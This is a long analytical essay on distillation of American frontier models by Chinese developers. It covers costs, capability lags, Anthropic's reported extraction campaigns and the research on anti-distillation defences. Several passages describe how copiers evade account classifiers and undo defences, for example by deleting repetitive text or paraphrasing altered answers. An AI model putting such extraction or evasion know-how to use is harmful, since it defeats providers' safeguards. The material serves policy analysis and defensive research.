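Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, which would make 100 billion tokens. At the same price, these would cost $2 million, about 1.4% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

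The true bill could be higher or lower. A follower that keeps only one answer in four has to buy four times as many, which would raise the smaller figure to $320,000. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff to write the prompts and check the results, and any cost of getting around a leader's restrictions. But part of the 100 billion tokens was probably text that MiniMax sent to the model, and providers charge less for that than for the model's answers.

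Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5× to 10× a year. If that continues, answers that cost $80,000 today would cost $8,000 to $16,000 a year from now. But the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year over the same period, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. The data will therefore keep getting cheaper for a follower that can use last year's teacher model, but may get more expensive for one that needs the newest.

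### Which parts of the follower's bill are known

In the cost account, the follower's cost as a share of the leader's is s(1 − f) + rf + A ÷ (S + R). The evidence is much stronger for some of these terms than for others.

| Term | Available figure | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| f, final runs as a share of the leader's spending | 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 | Estimate from investor documents that were partly projections |
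| r, share of the run cost that the follower bears | 26% to 69% after four months, 1.7% to 33% after a year | Measured rates that disagree widely and include waiting |
| A, cost of acquiring the leader's knowledge | $80,000 to $2 million for bought answers | Simple arithmetic with an assumed price; cost of staff unknown |
| s, share of the search cost that the follower bears | None | Guesswork |

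Most research is on r, which affects the total far less than s does. With f at 9.6%, lowering r from 69% to 26% reduces the follower's total bill by about 4 percentage points, while lowering s from 80% to 30% reduces it by 45. Buying answers adds little to the bill, since $2 million is 0.04% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The answers matter to the extent that they reduce s and r.

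If an AI follower's total cost were 65% of the leader's, as in Mansfield's average, and r were 50%, the follower would still be paying for about two-thirds of the search. That seems high for a company that can read published methods and query the leader's model at will, so s may be lower in AI.

Company budgets also suggest a lower figure. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, about 4% of OpenAI's total for 2024. If Z.ai's models had by then caught up with OpenAI's best models of 2024, its discount was far larger than any of Mansfield's averages. But 4% is probably too low. Z.ai's figure leaves out compute it did not rent and work from earlier years, while OpenAI's total includes spending on video and speech models and on research for later releases. Even if correcting for these differences raised the ratio fivefold, to about 20%, it would still be less than a third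 of Mansfield's average ratio of imitators' costs to innovators' costs.

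## How far behind do followers stay, and how much do they owe to distillation?

Outsiders can measure a follower's lag more directly than its savings, because companies keep their costs secret but have to release their models to earn money from them. To estimate the lag, outsiders test the follower's best model and find when the leader first had one as good. Estimates for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still range from about one month to eleven, depending on the tests and on whether the comparison is made backward or forward in time.

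### Looking back and looking forward

Looking back, the lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. Looking forward, it is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some scale and has been gaining L points a year, while the follower will gain F points a year. In months,

backward lag = 12 × G ÷ L

forward lag = 12 × G ÷ F

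Suppose a follower trails the leader by 8 points. If the leader has been gaining 16 points a year, it was at the follower's current score six months ago. If the follower gains 12 points a year from now on, it will reach the leader's current score in eight months. Most published lags use the first measure, because the second requires a forecast.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its capability score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released in April, though not to the general public. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent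 pace, they will match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give lags of about 8.6 and 8.8 months. All three forecasts use an estimated score for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published one only on its own version of the scale.

The scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them so that this formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved:

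expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

With a slope of 0.2, two models with capabilities of 150 and 158 should score 50% and 83% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but 98.2% and 99.6% on one with a difficulty of 130. The same gap in capability looks large on the first benchmark and negligible on the second, so a difference in percentages is a poor measure of a lag. The index also lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its weakness is that it reduces programming, mathematics and everything else to one number.

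### What distorts a lag

Companies release models at irregular intervals, and each release can change the measured lag overnight. On 19 April 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with a score of 149.9. OpenAI had reached practically the same score with GPT-5 in August 2025, 8.4 months earlier. On 20 April, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The first American model at or above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag fell to five months.

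Releases by the leaders have the opposite effect. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Analysts can smooth out these jumps by fitting a trend line to each side's releases, which gives a backward lag of 6.1 months for Kimi K3. But a trend line also hides any real change of pace.

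Leaders also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release. Followers hold models back too, so a measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month. For a follower that trains on a leader's outputs, however, the public date matters more than the internal one, because the follower cannot query a model before its release.

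The measured gap between followers and leaders can vary widely with the choice of tests. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. But it beat every American model on a web design leaderboard. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

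Lambert writes in *GLM-5.3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that many companies also buy training data to raise their scores on benchmarks where they are behind. He considers this standard industry practice, so it raises the leaders' scores too and shortens the measured lag only to the extent that followers do more of it. In an earlier post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he wrote that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

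### The latest measurements

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says DeepSeek's own report describes the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were one to three months old at the time. That implies a lag at least five months shorter than CAISI's estimate. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5. It was particularly weak in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, but nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

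Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a shorter lag on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

| Source | Comparison | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
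| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as The Decoder reports | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 1 to 3 months (implied) |
| AISI, as NDTV reports | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
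| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Apart from DeepSeek's claim and the Artificial Analysis figure, the recent estimates fall between four and eight months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the restrictions on chip exports to China, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. But CAISI used some private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, so its longer estimate of the lag may be at least partly due to better testing.

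It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was, CAISI found that it was growing, and the Artificial Analysis index showed little change. Epoch AI's two averages, seven months and then four, are weak evidence that it is shrinking, because one compares countries and the other compares open with closed models. The four-month average may also be too low, since Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

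Benchmark comparisons from autumn disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the gap on a benchmark called LiveBench was only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' relative scores. Neither comparison directly shows how many months behind the Chinese models are.

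### The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has published three sets of figures on what it considers unauthorised distillation of its Claude models. It counts exchanges, each made up of a request and the model's answer. On 23 February, it accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, it accused Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group that wants the United States to keep its technological lead, summarises that disclosure in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic published the largest counts in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

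| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April – 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May – July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May – July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
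| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no count for either. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's rate. Its total is much smaller than Alibaba's partly because it covers a shorter period.

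Every number in the table comes from Anthropic. The company attributes the campaigns to specific developers with "high confidence", based on account and request data that outsiders cannot inspect. It sells access to the models in question, and in February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls, a policy it already supported. SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern, still calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified.

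### The September advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026, the US NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's disclosures.

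According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They said Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They noted that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out whatever it had spent on such data. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not claim it had directed them.

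The advisory's accusations go beyond Anthropic's because they cover four American developers' models. It is unclear how much the agencies found out themselves and how much the developers told them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

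### What Chinese documents show

Reuters looked for evidence on the Chinese side in more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its review, published in November, appeared in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems; companies building software to automate the work; and specialists preparing the results for training.

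In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work, so it doesn't depend on the accusers' claims. It shows that the practice is common and researchers have been open about it. However, these projects were tiny compared with the campaigns that Anthropic alleges, and they don't show how much DeepSeek's or Moonshot's best models owe to distillation.

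The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, the regulators were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

### Why the number of exchanges does not measure the benefit

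A large number of exchanges may not bring a large benefit. In his February post, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. He concluded that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models' post-training meaningfully, but he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

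Anthropic's September count is more than ten times the one Lambert discussed. Under the same assumption, 190 million exchanges would be 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, or 95 to 240 times the Olmo 3 dataset. Supervised fine-tuning rarely uses nearly that much text, so much of it probably served other purposes.

Anthropic's descriptions of the campaigns support this. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already obtained. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers and tidy up conversations. Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers, and saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, as any software company might. Because the uses differ so much, adding them up doesn't show how much training data these companies obtained.

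Even the exchanges that become training data vary in value. Lambert notes that some teacher models' outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. A follower without access to Claude could also have used another model or paid people to write examples, so the benefit of the exchanges is only what they added over the next best source.

Some of the reported distillation also happened too late to have improved the models in question. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the 151 million exchanges it counts took place from May to July 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the first Qwen 3.5 models date from February and the first Qwen 3.6 models from the end of March, so these exchanges can't have contributed to those releases. Alibaba may have collected other answers earlier, or used these for updated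 versions. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July likewise came too late for the V4 model that CAISI tested in April.

A developer could measure the benefit properly only by training the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. The accused companies could do this but have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic says it found "significant uplift" in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

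### What similarity between models can show

Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones. Those that call themselves Claude very probably learned to do so from text that Claude wrote. But their developers may have collected that text from Anthropic's service, bought it from a reseller, downloaded it as part of a public dataset or found it on the web, where model-written text is now common. Two models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same websites and textbooks.

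Similarity is therefore better evidence of distillation if it exceeds the level normally found between independently developed models. Pairs of American models whose developers are unlikely to have trained on each other's outputs would be a useful baseline. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers, because a question usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. An increase in similarity to a particular Claude model soon after its release would also be hard to explain by common sources.

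None of this would show how much capability the follower gained. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style without its abilities. A follower could also do the reverse, rewriting a teacher model's solutions in its own format to learn the mathematics without the phrasing. Similarity can help establish that a company used a leader's outputs, but it is a poor measure of how far behind the company would be without them.

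### How much longer would the lag be without distillation?

The agencies wrote in the advisory that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. That doesn't show how much the companies gain from it. A US official went further, telling Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

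According to Hindustan Times, researchers think Chinese models are three to six months behind, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, cites a similar estimate from inside DeepSeek. One source told The Information that people there expected the gap to grow to nine months, from three to six, if American companies blocked distillation completely. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because DeepSeek and a Washington analyst have different interests, but neither estimate comes with a published method.

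A follower can keep progressing even as its lag grows. If it goes from four and a half months behind to nine over the course of a year, it still makes seven and a half months' worth of the leader's progress in that year. If it then matches the leader's pace again, the lag stays at nine months. Khan's estimate is therefore compatible with the view that losing access would slow followers only temporarily.

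The engineer Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, argues that people have greatly overstated the effect of distillation. Like Lambert, he credits the large gains to reinforcement learning, for which distilled data mainly provides a starting point. A developer without such data can have its model attempt problems many times, then train it on the successful attempts. He points to DeepSeek's R1-Zero as proof that example traces are not essential. He adds that American companies pay human experts for worked solutions and that Chinese companies could do the same.

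Millidge shows that followers could manage without distillation, but not that they could do so equally fast. He accepts that starting from scratch is less efficient, and in DeepSeek's own comparison of the two methods, the distilled model performed much better. Losing distillation would hurt companies that are short of chips more than Millidge's argument suggests. Lambert similarly argues that companies that can't buy enough chips can get more compute through API access to a strong model. But in February he doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap.

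Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, thinks they use distillation to make up for a shortage of good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that sell expert-written examples, and researchers told him that the local suppliers they had tried were poor. He expects such an industry to appear if there is demand for it, so losing access to distillation would set some companies back only temporarily. He thinks independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most, because large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. Xu noted at the time that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies, but it has since named Alibaba as by far the heaviest user and accused Xiaomi as well. If Anthropic is right, large companies also put a great deal of effort into distillation,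 which fits Xu's last point badly, though they may still need it less than the independents do.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Hindustan Times based its report on a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of his remarks. His admission is still notable evidence, because an executive has little reason to exaggerate his company's disadvantage, though he may have wanted an excuse for its weaker models.

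The history of the gap is weak evidence of how much followers owe to distillation. SCSP warns that when two countries' scores converge, the convergence does not establish its cause, and that benchmarks cannot separate Chinese engineers' own progress from the effects of distillation. SCSP read the gap from an Epoch AI chart as about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. The gap tripled during a year in which, according to the advisory, several companies began or continued their distillation campaigns. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing more, or it may have mattered less than how quickly American companies released new models.

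On this evidence, distillation plausibly shortens the lag by a few months for companies that rely on it. No published measurement supports the stronger claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close to the frontier.

### The autumn of 2026 as a test

Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder, and Anthropic says distillers now collect 90–99% less data. This lets researchers test the competing claims. If Khan and the people at DeepSeek are right, models that Chinese companies train after September should be up to about nine months behind. If Millidge is right, the lag should hardly change. If Xu is right, it should grow for a while and then stop growing, and the independent developers should be affected most.

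There are early signs that better safeguards against distillation are slowing followers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of these safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Another person said they had also slowed Moonshot, but that Moonshot had begun collecting outputs from Google's and Meta's models instead, so it can still distill from some American models. The report, carried by The Business Times, names neither source. Followers can also keep using answers they collected before the safeguards improved.

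A second American measure, which took effect on 19 November, makes the test harder to interpret. It restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, which rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A longer lag after 19 November could therefore come from a shortage of chips, training data or both.

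Comparing companies could help to separate the effects of the new safeguards from those of the chip rule. ByteDance says it had already given up distillation, so the safeguards should hardly affect it, while the chip rule might. If its lag stayed the same and Moonshot's grew, that would suggest that losing distillation had slowed Moonshot, provided that the two companies had lost similar amounts of computing power. The delay to GLM-5.5 is also more informative than a delay in 2027 would be, because Z.ai did most of the work before the chip rule.

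Researchers will need several releases to detect a change of this size. The 90% interval scaling01 gives for Kimi K3's score is 4.3 points wide, or three and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace of about 14 points a year. That is as large as the effect Khan predicts for a follower three or four months behind. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until the middle of 2027.

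## Can leaders make their models' outputs useless for copying?

Customers pay for answers that are correct, clear and complete, and the same qualities make an answer a good training example. A leader that makes its answers less useful to copiers therefore risks making them less useful to customers too. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the two uses are hard to separate because a model trained on the answers learns which response belongs to which prompt, which is also what customers pay for.

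A leader can avoid this problem only where copiers behave differently from customers. Copiers send many more requests, and they want the reasoning behind an answer at least as much as the answer itself. Most defences rely on one of these differences. A leader can also accept that some copying will happen and look for evidence of it in the follower's model.

### Checking accounts and traffic

A leader can refuse to serve copiers if it can recognise them. A single request to fix a program looks the same whoever sends it, so leaders look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic compares the wording of requests, how fast they arrive and how the accounts pay, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. It also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.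 When it finds a group of linked accounts, it tries to identify the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little.

Followers have nevertheless got round several of Anthropic's earlier measures, including some that protected reasoning traces.

These checks give honest customers less privacy and convenience, and block some of them by mistake. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service that handles a billion honest requests could wrongly block up to a million of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026. This makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but honest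 customers can also pay for answers they don't receive.

### Withholding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are valuable training data, and most customers can manage without them. OpenAI has shown only summaries since o1, and Anthropic does the same for its recent models. KultureGeek reports that for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the trace from that request. Users with new Anthropic accounts can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with the latest models, so some developers had to rewrite their software.

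Leaders have restricted other features too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers now restrict access to token probabilities, which researchers used in 2024 to extract part of a commercial model. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of the model's answer. Honest developers had used that feature to control the answer's format.

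Hiding the reasoning trace does not make the rest of the answer useless for copying. *When Internalization Fails* found that the text a model writes after reasoning is still good training data. For programming, the answer is itself a worked solution.

### Nine defences compared

Jiang tested several defences under the same conditions. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied each defence to these saved answers and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. This simulated the simplest possible copier, which asked each question once and trained on every answer it received.

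The nine defences fell into three categories. In the first, another model paraphrased the teacher's answers, at three strengths. In the second, the teacher gave deliberately wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts. In the third, a program either kept only the final answer, without the reasoning, or cut every answer off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The last column of the table shows how much each defence harmed honest users, measured by the drop in the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three tests.

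| Defence | Student's mathematics (MATH-500, %) | Student's programming (HumanEval+, %) | Student's conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
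| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Most of the defences failed against even this simple copier. Only removing the reasoning seriously hurt the student's scores, and only in mathematics. With 30% wrong answers, the student lost about one point in mathematics, while the teacher's accuracy fell from 78% to 60%. Many of the smaller differences are probably noise, since a score on 500 problems can easily move two points by chance.

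The result for removing the reasoning is hard to interpret. The teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though deleting the working from a finished answer should leave the final result unchanged. If the program lost or garbled many correct results, the student also trained on bad data, and the experiment overstates both the protection against copying and the teacher's loss of accuracy. OpenAI hid o1's traces without any such loss.

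The comparison also omits the student's score before distillation. Alibaba reported a score of 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full MATH test, which is higher than the undefended student's 67.8%. The test procedures may differ too much to compare the scores, but the student may have learned no mathematics from its teacher, leaving no gain for a defence to prevent. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, which may make distillation easier. The experiment shows that mild changes to answers do a student little harm, but it is weaker evidence about how much of a real gain each defence would block.

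### Answering copiers in a style that is hard to learn from

Some researchers have tried to keep answers correct while making them worse as training examples. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) does this by changing the teacher model's style when it answers a suspected copier. It uses four styles: a stream of informal working, a digression into an irrelevant problem, a false start that the model later corrects, and dense technical jargon.

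Their method changes the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes for every token. It has four steps:

1. The teacher, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, answers 200 problems twice, once normally and once in the chosen style.
2. For a given layer, a program averages the activations over each answer and subtracts the normal average from the styled one. The mean of these differences over all 200 problems is the steering vector, a direction that leads from the normal style to the new one.
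3. The program scales this vector to a length of 1 and calls it v. When the teacher answers a suspected copier, the program replaces the activations x of each token with x + α × |x| × v, where |x| is the length of x and α sets the strength. With α at 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the activations themselves.
4. The program switches between the four styles from one request to the next, so that a copier cannot easily learn to recognise any one of them.

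Ngo and Chattopadhyay then trained four small models on the altered answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the students lost about 9–11% of accuracy compared with students trained on normal answers. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6–7%. The losses were similar on the harder MATH500 but much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The digressions did the most damage on GSM8K, lowering one student's accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any of the other three styles.

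Honest customers still receive normal answers under this scheme, provided a detector can tell who is copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume such a detector but do not build one. When they altered half of the training answers, the students did about as well as with none altered. The students did markedly worse only when 75% were altered, so the detector would have to catch around three-quarters of a follower's requests.

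A leader with such a good detector could refuse those requests, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a refusal warns the copier, who can move to new accounts, whereas altered answers waste the copier's money until the training run gives poor results. However, the damage is easy to repair. A general model with 14 billion parameters could rewrite the answers so that they were easy to learn from again, although an older paraphrasing program did not manage this. Large developers routinely clean their training data with language models, so they might undo the defence without knowing it existed.

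Secret changes also carry a risk for the leader, because a customer whom the detector flags by mistake gets worse answers without knowing why. In June 2026, customers objected to hidden safeguards in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, against requests related to developing frontier models. Anthropic had hidden these safeguards because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so visible ones take longer to build. After the objections, it made them visible and apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Fable 5 already handled distillation attempts openly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how it passed the requests it detected to the weaker Opus 4.8.

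### Why published successes are hard to compare

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the choice of each token. A small stand-in for the follower's model estimates how much each possible next token would harm a student that trained on it. The teacher then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

p × exp(λ × h)

where p is the teacher's normal probability, h is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength. Suppose that "so" and "therefore" are equally likely, each with a probability of 50%. If λ × h is 1 for "therefore" and 0 for "so", the teacher will choose "therefore" 73% of the time. A reader would barely notice one such change, but over thousands of tokens the changes add up to text that teaches badly.

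The method makes the teacher model considerably worse for honest users. When it lowered student models' accuracy by about 40%, the teacher's own accuracy fell by about 20%. It also slows the teacher down, since the stand-in model has to run alongside it.

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and the same 5,231 GSM8K problems. They noticed that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported figure. The deletion required no extra requests to the teacher and no knowledge of how the defence worked.

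The same defence can look strong or weak depending on what the tester allows the copier to do. Libon and colleagues argue that every test should state how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the service lets it send and see. The number of requests matters separately from the number of prompts, because a copier with 5,000 prompts can ask each one twice and keep the better answer only if it can make 10,000 requests.

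Most published tests of these defenses assume a copier that asks each question once and doesn't clean the answers. Libon and colleagues found this assumption in tests of antidistillation sampling, in Jiang's comparison, and in tests of several methods in which a program rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. Companies that collect millions of exchanges and employ engineers to process them are much more capable than this copier. Jiang acknowledges that the comparison's results are therefore an upper limit on the protection these defenses provide.

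The tests also measure different things. Savani and colleagues reported how much the student's performance fell for a given drop in the teacher's. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also reported the student's loss, but they assumed that honest users would see no drop in quality, and they tested different teachers and students. Nobody can tell from these results which method would better protect a commercial model.

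Other areas of machine-learning security give some reason for pessimism. Defences against manipulated images or attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules, for example, have repeatedly worked in their developers' own tests and then failed against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Libon and colleagues warn that regulators and company lawyers may rely on a distillation defence that has passed only an easy test.

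Some companies already use such methods. According to Libon and colleagues, the leaked source code of Claude Code showed that Anthropic had secretly added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions, and that it summarised the reasoning between a model's actions. No one has published a measurement of how much these methods reduced what a student model could learn.

### Finding evidence of copying afterwards

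A watermark is a statistical pattern that a leader hides in its model's text. In a well-known 2023 scheme, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues used each token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then made the model slightly more likely to choose a green token next. If the two groups are the same size, an ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 almost certainly carries the watermark.

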